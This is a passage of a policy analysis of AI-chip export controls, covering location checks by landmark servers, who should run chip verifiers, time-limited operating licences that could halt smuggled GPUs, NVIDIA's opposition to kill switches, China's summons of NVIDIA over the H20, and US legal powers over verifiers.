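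CSET recommends that BIS hold off on imposing this and first let companies use any method that meets the criteria, so that industry can develop and test its own solutions. BIS could later make one method compulsory or keep the choice open. The Act's four mechanisms fit the first stage well, though some, such as company statements, might not meet CSET's criteria.

CSET differs from the Act on reporting. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, checking that it is there and reporting any mismatch, even if the chip changes hands several times. This matters because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, as Feldgoise told Tavenner. If each seller is responsible only for its own sale, the last one may be a shell company that has since closed. CSET names BIS, the chip designers and trusted third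 parties as candidates for the job.

| Candidate | What it would bring | What would go wrong most easily |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Licence records, intelligence and the power to punish | Too few people to follow up leads, and foreign distrust |
| Chip designers | Certificates, reference values and knowledge of the firmware | Each would judge its own customers, under its own system |
| A trusted third party | One system for all makes of chip | It would need data from both the chip designers and BIS |

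CSET's firmest recommendation is that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that receive reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. The body that runs the servers need not be responsible for reporting. A contractor could measure how far a chip is from Singapore without knowing who owns it or where the licence allows it to be, and BIS could compare the measurement with its own records. Neither would then hold all the information, which would limit the damage from a leak.

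A contractor certified under CSET's proposal would be independent of NVIDIA but not of the US government, which could withdraw the certification. The proposal solves the problem that matters most to the US government, a seller inspecting its own market, but it does much less for a foreign government that is worried about the US.

### The shortcomings CSET stresses

CSET is more cautious about location checks than many who cite it. It concludes that the checks would cost a "feasible but non-trivial" amount, generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it warns that their shortcomings are significant enough to limit their net value and have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

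One shortcoming is that the system needs a secure place on the chip to sign replies. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical essay by Mark Dalton for the R Street Institute, follows CSET's analysis of three options. Signing in ordinary software is cheapest but least secure. Signing in dedicated hardware is most secure but doesn't help with chips that customers already have. CSET recommends signing in firmware, which falls between the two and which NVIDIA could update on existing chips. However, firmware signing needs a protected area that some controlled chips lack.

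Dalton objects that firmware is only the least bad of the three. He argues that a network path into the protected area of a chip would defeat that area's purpose of keeping data safe from everyone outside. This goes too far, because GPUs already accept a nonce from a remote verifier and return a signed report, and a timed ping could use the same exchange. But new code does carry a risk, because a bug in firmware that the law requires would be on every exported chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that allied countries relying on the same chips would share the harm.

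Dalton also considers attacks on the landmark servers. An attacker could flood them with traffic until they stopped answering, or delay messages so that the system had less information about every chip. If BIS treated lost connections as violations, a rival state could use such an attack to make thousands of honest operators look guilty. Smugglers could also place chips where the estimate is ambiguous, such as near a border between a permitted country and a forbidden one. No verifier, public or private, could resolve that ambiguity without more servers near the border or an on-site inspector.

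### What the servers cost

IAPS estimates that a global system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

Dalton quotes a range of 39 to 500 servers from CSET's report. At the same price, 39 servers would cost $975,000 a year. IAPS's other figure is under $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only version for several years. That must describe something smaller than a worldwide network, because $1 million would pay for only ten servers over four years.

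The number of servers determines how much the checks can show. A few dozen could show that a chip is not in China if they are close to the main data centres, but if one failed, a whole region might go unchecked. Hundreds would provide overlapping coverage and spares. Even the highest cost estimate, $12.5 million a year, is only a little over 1% of the $1 billion in chips that reportedly reached China in three months. Spread over a million chips, it would be $12.50 per chip each year, for hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

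These sums leave out most staff costs. Chip designers would have to write, test and maintain the firmware, and other staff would have to keep the servers' registered addresses correct and respond to customers whose chips fail. Inspectors would also have to visit suspicious sites, because the network alone might not catch anyone.

### BIS as the operator

BIS could afford the server network, which would have taken between 1.3% and 6.5% of the $191 million Congress gave it for fiscal year 2024. Staffing is the tighter limit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. In 2024, BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, who also check other controlled goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. A system that produced 20,000 alarms would overwhelm them unless software sorted the alarms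 first and BIS hired people to follow up on those that remained.

Running a verification network around the clock is also a different job from reviewing licence applications. BIS would need engineers who understand each vendor's attestation format, and would compete for them with the companies it regulates. It could hire a contractor, but the contractor would then run the network in practice, and BIS would still need enough expertise to notice its mistakes.

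BIS has strong legal authority abroad. US export law still applies to a chip after it is sold, and the government can bar a company that refuses to cooperate from buying more American chips. That threat works best on companies that still want to buy them. But BIS officers cannot enter a data centre in Kuala Lumpur without the host government's consent. A US agency would need at least the host government's tolerance to run its own servers in another country, whereas a private company can rent server space like any other customer. Some countries also restrict the export of data. Huizenga's text requires the Secretary to propose how the rules would work in those countries, but does not provide a solution.

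One large benefit of BIS running the verifier itself is that it would see the raw data, not only another operator's list of failures. It could recheck old results and spot patterns across chipmakers that no single vendor would notice, such as NVIDIA and AMD chips from one reseller that stop responding in the same week.

BIS also has evidence that others lack. According to Tavenner, it finds diversion today through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on end users overseas. An official who has just read a tip about a warehouse might learn much more than a contractor from the timing of a reply sent from there. But if a contractor passed on every signed reply unfiltered, BIS could get nearly the same benefit without having to run the servers or maintain the network.

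If BIS ran the verifier itself, it would still depend on the chip designers to certify the keys. The June text might reduce this dependence, because it lets the Secretary demand essential information about the mechanisms from anyone who designs the chips. Commerce could use this power to obtain a copy of each exported chip's certificate. BIS could then keep recognising the chips if a designer's service closed, as Intel's did, though it would still rely on the designer to learn of newly leaked keys.

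A government verifier could also face political pressure, because it answers to officials who may want more sales to China one year and stricter controls the next. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, places US policy between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, with a middle path more likely than either. An official deciding whether to pursue 200 GPUs that aren't reporting might therefore also be weighing a trade negotiation. Awkward results would be harder to ignore if a contractor had to pass on every result and keep copies that Congress could request.

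### A laboratory between NVIDIA and China

BIS already delegates one check on exported chips. Under a January 2026 rule, it reviews applications to sell NVIDIA's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export to confirm their technical capabilities. The exporter itself certifies that it meets other conditions, including that enough chips remain for American buyers.

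This division of labour is sensible because the laboratory answers a narrow question that it can settle by measurement, and BIS still decides on the licence. A laboratory could not determine whether the sales are wise. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term, apparently without slowing China's effort to replace American chips.

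The case shows that BIS can use third-party verification without waiting for a new institution, but testing a chip before it ships is much easier than tracking it afterwards. The laboratory has the chip in hand, and NVIDIA wants the sale, so it has reason to cooperate. BIS can have a second laboratory repeat the test on another sample. If the laboratory closed for a month, shipments would be late, but chips already delivered would not be affected. A location check has to work for years on a machine in somebody else's building, and its result may be out of date within a day.

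Independence from the exporter also leaves open who pays the verifier. A laboratory that NVIDIA chose and paid could lose its next order to a competitor if it gave a strict result. BIS could avoid this by assigning laboratories itself and collecting the fee from the exporter, and could do the same for landmark servers. The government is not entirely neutral either, because it earns money from some of these shipments. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on chips such as the H200 that pass through the United States on their way abroad.

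### A company that wants the work

GeoComply, a company best known for confirming that online gamblers are in a place where betting is legal, has already presented itself as a verifier. Its February 2026 paper with the American Security Fund, a policy group, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, urges Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. The paper argues that US export controls rely on trust when they should rely on verification, and that smuggling networks, shell companies and third countries exploit this. It also calls BIS "chronically understaffed and under-resourced".

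The Act would create a market for GeoComply's product. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* is a sales page that offers to "Detect chip smuggling" and invites exporters to book a demonstration. The company's diagnosis could still be right, and Transformer's reporting supports its point about the shortage of staff at BIS. But that shortage could also be a reason to hire more staff, which a software company is unlikely to propose.

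Experience with verifying gamblers' locations would only partly apply to chips. A phone can report satellite signals and nearby Wi-Fi networks, but a GPU in a server rack has neither, so a chip verifier would have to rely on timed and signed replies. A smuggler with a rack of GPUs also has millions of dollars at stake, compared with the few hundred a gambler might win by faking a location, and can afford to extract a key or build a relay. Before certifying any company, BIS would need to hire people to attack the system with real chips and publish how often they succeeded.

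A vendor like GeoComply could also end up with the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid. If exporters and data centres buy their location checks from a company of their choice, a verifier known for raising few alarms would sell better. CSET's single certified operator would not compete for their business, but it would be a monopoly. BIS would find it hard to dismiss the operator for poor work, since withdrawing its certification would immediately leave every exporter without an accepted ping check. Certifying two operators and requiring each to keep its data in a form the other can read would cost a few million dollars more a year, but BIS could then replace one with the other.

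## Chips that need a renewed licence to run

If a certified operator's landmark servers failed, BIS would stop getting location checks, but every chip would keep computing. Some policy researchers want a stronger tool that would let an AI chip work only while it held an unexpired permission, a small file signed by an outside body. If the chip failed a check, that body could refuse to renew the permission, and the chip would stop working once the permission expired, wherever it was. The researchers call this permission a licence, but it is separate from the export licence that BIS grants a seller.

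### From CNAS to Bill Foster

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licenses" for data-centre AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips*. A security module on each chip would stop it from running without a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, much as some software stops working without a renewed product key. CNAS wanted a way to act against owners who had obtained chips in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check.

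Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, described a similar scheme that year and called it "offline licensing". According to Ansari, chips under the RAND scheme would drop to 1% of normal performance when a licence expired. The RAND researchers compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that locks some features of a processor until the customer pays for them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) then presented a detailed design that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update.

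Bill Foster, the Chip Security Act's cosponsor, said in a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), that owners of AI chips should periodically have to ask an entity controlled by "the trusted democracies of the world" for permission to keep running them. He reasons that six or eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, control the choke points in making AI chips and so share responsibility for where the chips end up. He also thinks other democracies would not accept a US president deciding alone whose GPUs keep running, and suggests splitting the signing key so that, for example, any four of six countries could issue a licence.

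Foster's licences would last six months, and at each renewal owners would report what they were doing with their chips. He hopes the conditions for getting a licence would give AI safety conferences something concrete to negotiate. The bill he was describing called only for a study of licensing. He does not say in the talk who would staff the new body, how a country could join it or what an owner could do if refused a licence.

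### How a chip checks its licence

The regulator signs the licence with a private key, and the chip stores only the matching public key, so an owner who took the chip apart would find nothing in it that could forge a licence. In attestation, by contrast, the chip holds the private key and signs a report.

Petrie's licence names one chip, has its own number and sets an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. When the chip starts up or exhausts its allowance, it looks in its memory for a new licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is a sensible figure and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. The licence's number must also be higher than any the chip has already used, so that the owner cannot reuse a licence. If the licence passes these checks, the chip records the number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally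 while the meter counts down. At zero, the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

To renew a licence, the owner sends the regulator the chips' identity numbers, by email in the simplest version, and loads the signed files the regulator sends back. The chips don't need a network connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that an isolated data centre could receive its licences by physical delivery.

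Before signing a chip's renewed licence, the regulator can require a passing attestation report and a location check. For the location check, Foster suggests putting a trusted device inside the data centre, perhaps a locked-down iPhone wired to the network, that would challenge each GPU. A signed reply within 10 microseconds would put the GPU within about a mile of the device. If the verifier reports a failed check, the regulator can halt the chip by refusing renewal before anyone has visited, whereas with attestation alone a failure only gives an inspector a reason to visit.

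The way a chip measures its term affects how easily an owner can stretch it. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. For a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second, that is

10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 days

of continuous work. An idle chip would take longer to use it up, and an owner could hoard licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof, through attestation, that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. Foster would instead have the chip compare an expiry date with a trusted timer, so an owner could not save up unused time. But in his description the chip makes the comparison when it starts up. Unless the firmware also checks while the chip is running, a cluster that nobody restarts could outlive its licence.

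The regulator's control over the chips would also depend on NVIDIA's cooperation. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which NVIDIA signs, so NVIDIA could replace the key or remove the licence check by releasing a new version.

### What current chips lack

Petrie estimates that a chipmaker could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years. The estimates differ mainly because Petrie allows for a first version that a well-equipped attacker with physical access could defeat, while CNAS includes the work of making the hardware resist or reveal tampering.

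| What the chip needs | What an owner could do without it | Current chips |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware that the chip verifies at start-up, with older versions blocked | Install a version with no licence check | The H100 has both features, but Foster finds NVIDIA's documents unclear on whether a debug mode can bypass them |
| Protected memory for the numbers of used licences | Use one licence for ever | The H100 appears to have some, but the free space is unknown |
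| A meter or clock that the owner cannot alter | Slow the countdown | The H100 has usage counters, but Ansari notes that NVIDIA built them for debugging |
| Resistance to physical attack | Rewire the chip around the lock | Needs the most work |

A shortage of protected memory would limit how often licences could be renewed. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence permanently used up one bit, a chip with 100 unused bits and a five-year life would need licences that lasted at least 18 days on average.

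Licensing would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China, because nobody can force a firmware update onto a machine that its owner keeps offline. For other chips already sold, Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment by BIS on future purchases, which should persuade companies that want to keep buying. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes phasing in such requirements for exports, since some of the mechanisms need years of research before they are secure.

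Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, later proposed building the lock into the circuits of new chips. Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, whereas one weak point is usually enough to get into a system.

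Each block would generate its own nonce and accept only a licence signed for that nonce. The regulator's public key would be part of the chip's wiring, so the chipmaker could not change it after manufacture. This would make the regulator independent of the chipmaker, but if someone stole the matching private key, every chip with that wiring would accept forged licences for as long as it was in use.

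### Surviving an outage or revoking quickly

In Petrie's embedded design, the regulator stops a chip by declining to renew its licence, because a smuggler could block an order to stop by disconnecting the chip and shielding it from radio signals. The regulator then has to wait for the current licence to expire. This delay also lets honest owners keep using their chips when the licensing service fails.

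Suppose licences last 24 hours and chips renew every 12 hours, at times spread evenly through the day. When the service fails, each chip has between 12 and 24 hours left. The first chips stop after 12 hours. By the end of an 18-hour outage, the share that has stopped is

(18 − 12) / 12 = 50%

and after 24 hours every chip has stopped. A revocation takes between 12 and 24 hours to bite, depending on when the chip last renewed.

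| | 24-hour licence, renewed every 12 hours | 30-day licence, renewed every 15 days | 30-day licence, renewed every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stopped by the end of an 18-hour outage | Half | None | None |
| First chips stop after | 12 hours | 15 days | 29.5 days |
| All chips stop after | 24 hours | 30 days | 30 days |
| Time for a revocation to bite | 12 to 24 hours | 15 to 30 days | 29.5 to 30 days |

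The second and fourth rows share a number in each column. If licences last *L* and chips renew every *R*, every chip can keep running through an outage of *L* − *R*, and no revocation can take effect sooner than that. Renewing a 30-day licence twice a day makes revocation slower on average than renewing it less often, because each chip's licence always has almost 30 days left.

For export control, a 30-day licence is clearly better than a 24-hour one. A diverted cluster could run for another month, but that is less than 2% of a five-year working life. If the licensing service had run on NVIDIA's GPU Cloud, the platform's six-day incident in September 2026 would have stopped every chip on 24-hour licences and none on 30-day licences. The case for short licences is that they stop chips sooner in an emergency. Petrie wants a switch partly in case a developer discovers that a common way of building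 AI leads to dangerous systems, and 30 days could then be too long. He suggests licences that last days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

The table assumes that no chip restarts. In Petrie's embedded design, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. A power cut during a licensing outage would then leave a data centre unable to restart, even if it had renewed its 30-day licences that morning. His firmware design is more resilient because, although a restart wipes out the rest of the current licence, the chip can switch to a spare in its memory. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes signed compute licences for AI agents, includes the rule that nothing may depend on reaching the governing body while a model is running. A licensing scheme for chips should extend that rule to restarts.

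Short licences also lead to more failed renewals, because chips renew more often. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that even rare false alerts can disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. Suppose that one renewal in 100,000 fails in error. If each GPU in a 10,000-GPU cluster renewed twice a day, the cluster would have a failure about every five days, and its operator would have 12 hours to fix it. With renewals every 15 days, the cluster would have a failure about every 150 days, and the operator would have 15 days to fix it.

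### The dispute over kill switches

In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in its chips, the company publicly rejected any such control. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the statement to David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists uses of the company's GPUs, including in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

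NVIDIA cites the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993. It protected communications but let the government decipher them, and researchers soon found serious flaws. NVIDIA prefers optional software that the customer controls, such as tools for monitoring a GPU's performance.

CNAS had already argued that operating licences need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. In a later primer, CNAS (2024) contrasted a notorious NSA design with Apple's Secure Enclave, a module in iPhones and MacBooks that helps deter theft by letting only legitimate firmware and operating systems run. Supporters can also fairly object to the list of medical scanners and radar, since CNAS aims its proposal mainly at specialised data-centre chips.

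The Clipper comparison is weak because the Clipper Chip let the government read people's messages, whereas a licence lets a regulator stop a chip without seeing any data on it. The licensing mechanism can also be entirely public. The Secure Enclave comparison is weak too, because Apple's module protects owners from thieves, while a licence restrains the owner. The parking-brake image describes that restraint quite well. Supporters most need to answer NVIDIA's remaining argument, that a switch creates a single point of failure.

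Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* notes that the chip bill would not have required a kill switch, but reports that some policy experts worry tracking could lead to more intrusive controls. They have some grounds for this worry, because Foster had said two months before NVIDIA's statement that he expected time-limited licences to be important eventually, and the June 2026 text of the bill leaves the government free to require them.

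NVIDIA has since built a switch of its own, Sentry, which can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds if the agent crosses a security boundary (Lacsina, 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*). This is consistent with the 2025 statement as long as the machine's owner controls the switch.

James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reports that a bill before Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down AI models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. A chip licence has the advantage of also working on smugglers nobody has identified, whom the government cannot fine.

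### What a stolen key could do

In Petrie's designs, a thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licences but could not order chips to stop, because the chips accept only permission to run. The usual fear is that the thief could switch off thousands of machines at once, but the thief could halt machines directly only if the designers added a stop order, which is a good reason not to add one, or if the thief also had the chipmaker's firmware key and a way to install firmware.

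The regulator's response to the theft of the signing key would harm honest owners. To shut out the forger, the regulator would move chips to a new key through a firmware update. If it then stopped signing with the old key, every honest machine that had missed the update would halt when its licence expired. The smuggler would skip the update and keep running on forged licences.

Losing the key would be worse than having it copied. Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips, since nobody could sign another licence. With 24-hour licences, a whole fleet would stop working within a day. With 30-day licences, the owners and the regulator would have at least 15 days to prepare, though in the embedded design they could not rewire the chips. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, though each backup is another place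 from which the key could be stolen. He also recommends a separate key for each batch of chips. With a million chips in 20 equal batches, losing one key would stop 50,000 of them.

Splitting the key among several parties, as Foster suggests, protects against a single thief or hostile official, but it does not mean that people from several governments would consider each licence. Petrie's illustrative figures of a million chips, 1,000 security blocks per chip and two licences per block each day imply two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Only computers can sign that fast. Officials would write the rules that the computers follow, and a mistake in those rules would reach every chip within one licence term.

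### Refusing a renewal fairly

Petrie explicitly leaves the question of how authorities should decide outside his embedded design. That question may matter more to an owner than the circuitry, because a regulator that controls renewals can stop the chips by not signing, without ever announcing a revocation. The operator of a stopped cluster in Kuala Lumpur would not know whether a server had crashed, an inspector suspected smuggling or trade talks had gone badly. The regulator should therefore have to send a signed refusal that identifies the chips, the rule and the evidence.

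The grounds for refusing renewal should be public and narrow, such as a confirmed theft, a chip in a forbidden country or a leaked device key. Old firmware should not be enough. Intel's mistaken rule of May 2025 gave some machines a worse status than it should have, and NVIDIA's memory repair made working GPUs look altered. If renewal had automatically required a clean verdict, either error could have stopped honest owners' machines. If a regulator only suspects diversion, a temporary suspension, like the certificate hold that NVIDIA applies to pre-release drivers, would be easier to undo than a permanent revocation.

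The numbers in the outage calculation also determine how long an owner has to appeal a refusal. If a regulator refuses to renew a 30-day licence at the 15-day mark, the owner has 15 days to contest the decision before the chips stop. If it refuses to renew a 24-hour licence at the halfway point, the owner has 12 hours, which is too little time even to find a lawyer. The regulator could also issue seven-day licences while an appeal was pending, unless it already had proof that the chip was in a forbidden country. This would give some smugglers a few extra weeks, but without it an honest cloud company could lose its customers if a mistaken refusal took its GPUs offline for a month.

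An appeal also needs a reviewer who is independent of the officials who refused the licence and can order the regulator to sign it. The June text of the Chip Security Act gives owners little recourse and would not provide such a reviewer. NVIDIA would be a poor choice for the role. Petrie thinks chipmakers should not decide on licences at all, since they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal, though they could distribute licences that a regulator had approved. The reviewer would also need the original signed reports, because a "fail" result alone would leave nothing to examine.

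Refusals to renew licences for a whole class of chips need the tightest limits, because hospitals and laboratories may rent the same model of GPU as the suspect. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises full-chip kill switches for disrupting other work on a shared system, and favours slowing chips by varying amounts. RAND's fallback to 1% of normal speed is almost as severe as a shutdown, since a one-day job would take 100 days. A cap at half speed would contain many risks while leaving essential services usable.

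A regulator could also be required to get a second authority's consent before refusing renewals to more than one site at a time. An emergency order against a whole chip model could lapse after two weeks unless the reviewer confirmed it. Separate keys for separate batches would help enforce these limits if different bodies held them. A single office holding all 20 keys could still refuse every batch at once.

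## China's objections to American-controlled chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned NVIDIA to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with US export rules. The CAC was worried about location tracking and remote shutdown, functions that American legislators and researchers had been proposing. The summons is a rare official response by a state to the prospect of American-run checks on chips in its country, though Beijing also had other reasons to reject the H20.

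### What the regulator cited

The CAC gave two grounds for summoning NVIDIA, according to the English version of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking functions, and American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. It did not name the experts or describe a test, a flaw or a suspicious signal from an H20. The official report in China Daily (2025) gives the same two grounds.

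The lawmakers had made that call. The Chip Security Act had been introduced two months earlier, and a week earlier the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location verification on advanced chips. The claim that the technology was mature was at most half right. H100 chips had signed timed replies in demonstrations, but remote shutdown still existed only as designs.

The summons was a mild legal step. According to Geopolitechs, it does not normally count as a penalty, and fines for the company would probably not exceed 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much worse. The CAC opened one into the US memory maker Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

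NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). Within days it published its longer statement against kill switches. NVIDIA's denial covered only the chips as they were then. Even if a laboratory examined an H20 and found no backdoor, that finding would not apply to the next firmware release, which only NVIDIA can sign. The CAC had asked for supporting documents, but no document could prove that NVIDIA would never add a backdoor.

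### Approved in Washington, held up in Beijing

Over the following weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices most strongly discouraged using the chips for government and national security work, including work by private companies. NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, later told investors that H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter to April.

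China also resisted the more powerful H200. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, and BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. The US then approved far more chips than China let in.

| What the figure counts | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and AMD chips for China that BIS approved | More than 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
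| H200s that Beijing might admit in total | Possibly fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| H200s that several large internet companies had obtained | About 10,000 each | Early November 2026 |

The first figure comes from records that a House committee released. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that these records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". The other figures come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story that relies mainly on unnamed sources.

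In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under case-by-case Chinese import licences. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

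On 17 November Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive between Huang's resignation and his return later that month, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping any. She did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

These numbers fit together badly. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had all been part of that quarter's sales, each would have cost

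$2.4 billion / 600,000 = $4,000,

a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either NVIDIA had not recorded most of them as sales to China that quarter, or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believed. On either reading, American export rules were no longer the main thing keeping H200s out of China.

### Security, industry or leverage

Real security concerns would explain why the notices were strictest about government work. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices remotely through hidden functions, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips.

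Security concerns explain China's later decisions less well. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, but should favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). A chip with a hidden off-switch would be at least as dangerous in training as in inference, because it could interrupt weeks of work and would handle a company's most valuable secrets. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of NVIDIA's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. A government that believed American chips were sabotaged would presumably have discouraged these orders, though Beijing could still block the deliveries.

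Industrial policy explains the split between training and inference. Chinese chips cannot yet match the H200, which is especially useful for training, so Beijing allows some H200 imports for that purpose and reserves the rest of the market for Chinese manufacturers. Imports were low despite strong demand. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier.

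American officials had also given Beijing a reason to protect its industry. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could curb Huawei's growth in China.

The best evidence that Beijing was bargaining is the timing of the summons. It came two weeks after Washington reversed its ban on the H20 and days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm (Chen 2025, *For Nvidia*). Huang had met senior Chinese officials only weeks before (Bloomberg Law 2025, *China Summons Nvidia to Discuss Security Risks of H20 Chip*). But if Beijing had mainly wanted leverage, it should have relaxed when Washington offered the better H200, and it still kept most of those chips out. Bargaining may explain the date of the summons, but it explains the policy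 that followed only if Beijing was holding out for something else, such as the newer Blackwell chips.

Industrial policy therefore looks like China's main motive by 2026, with security doubts mattering most where the state's own secrets were at stake. The two motives overlap, because depending on an American supplier is a risk even if its chips contain nothing hidden. NVIDIA's unexplained halt in November is an example. A more neutral verifier might have eased the fear of tracking, but it would not have persuaded Beijing to give up on building its own chips.

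### What American law could make a verifier do

Suppose, though, that Beijing's security doubts were entirely sincere. Would it matter to China whether NVIDIA or BIS ran the verifier?

In August 2025 NVIDIA distinguished built-in controls from optional software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". Its conduct since then has made that distinction less clear. Fleet Intelligence, once optional, is becoming compulsory for some foreign cloud companies. NVIDIA has also told data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). It has announced that it is applying the Commerce Department's remote access rules worldwide and wants Congress to put them in statute.

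Customers know about all of these measures, so none of them is a backdoor. But a foreign ministry would see a company that helps carry out US policy, sometimes doing more than the law requires.

US law can also compel a company to help, though its powers are much firmer for some purposes than for others.

| What Washington might want | Possible legal route | How firm the power is | Would the chip's owner find out? |
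|---|---|---|---|
| Records of which chips somebody checked, and from where | Warrants, national security letters, foreign intelligence law | Firm, if the verifier counts as a communications or computing provider | Perhaps not, because the company may be under a secrecy order |
| An end to service for one customer | Sanctions and export controls | Firm | Usually, because the service stops |
| Revocation of a sound chip's certificate | Export licence conditions or emergency economic powers | Untested | At the next check, though perhaps without the reason |
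| A false verdict, or firmware with a hidden function | The All Writs Act | Doubtful | Perhaps never |

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and remote computing providers to hand over data they control, even if the servers are abroad. An American company would therefore gain little legal protection by running a verifier in Riyadh. The FBI can also use national security letters to demand basic customer records without a judge's prior approval and to forbid the company from disclosing the request, although the company can challenge the ban in court.

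Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the US government secretly direct providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and in 2024 Congress extended it to more kinds of companies. It is unclear whether a chip verifier counts as a provider under these laws. If it does, the government could obtain the internet addresses and chip identities that NVIDIA collects when it checks chips.

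The government's power to make a company write harmful code is much less certain. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone. A magistrate judge in New York had rejected a similar request, and no higher court settled the question.

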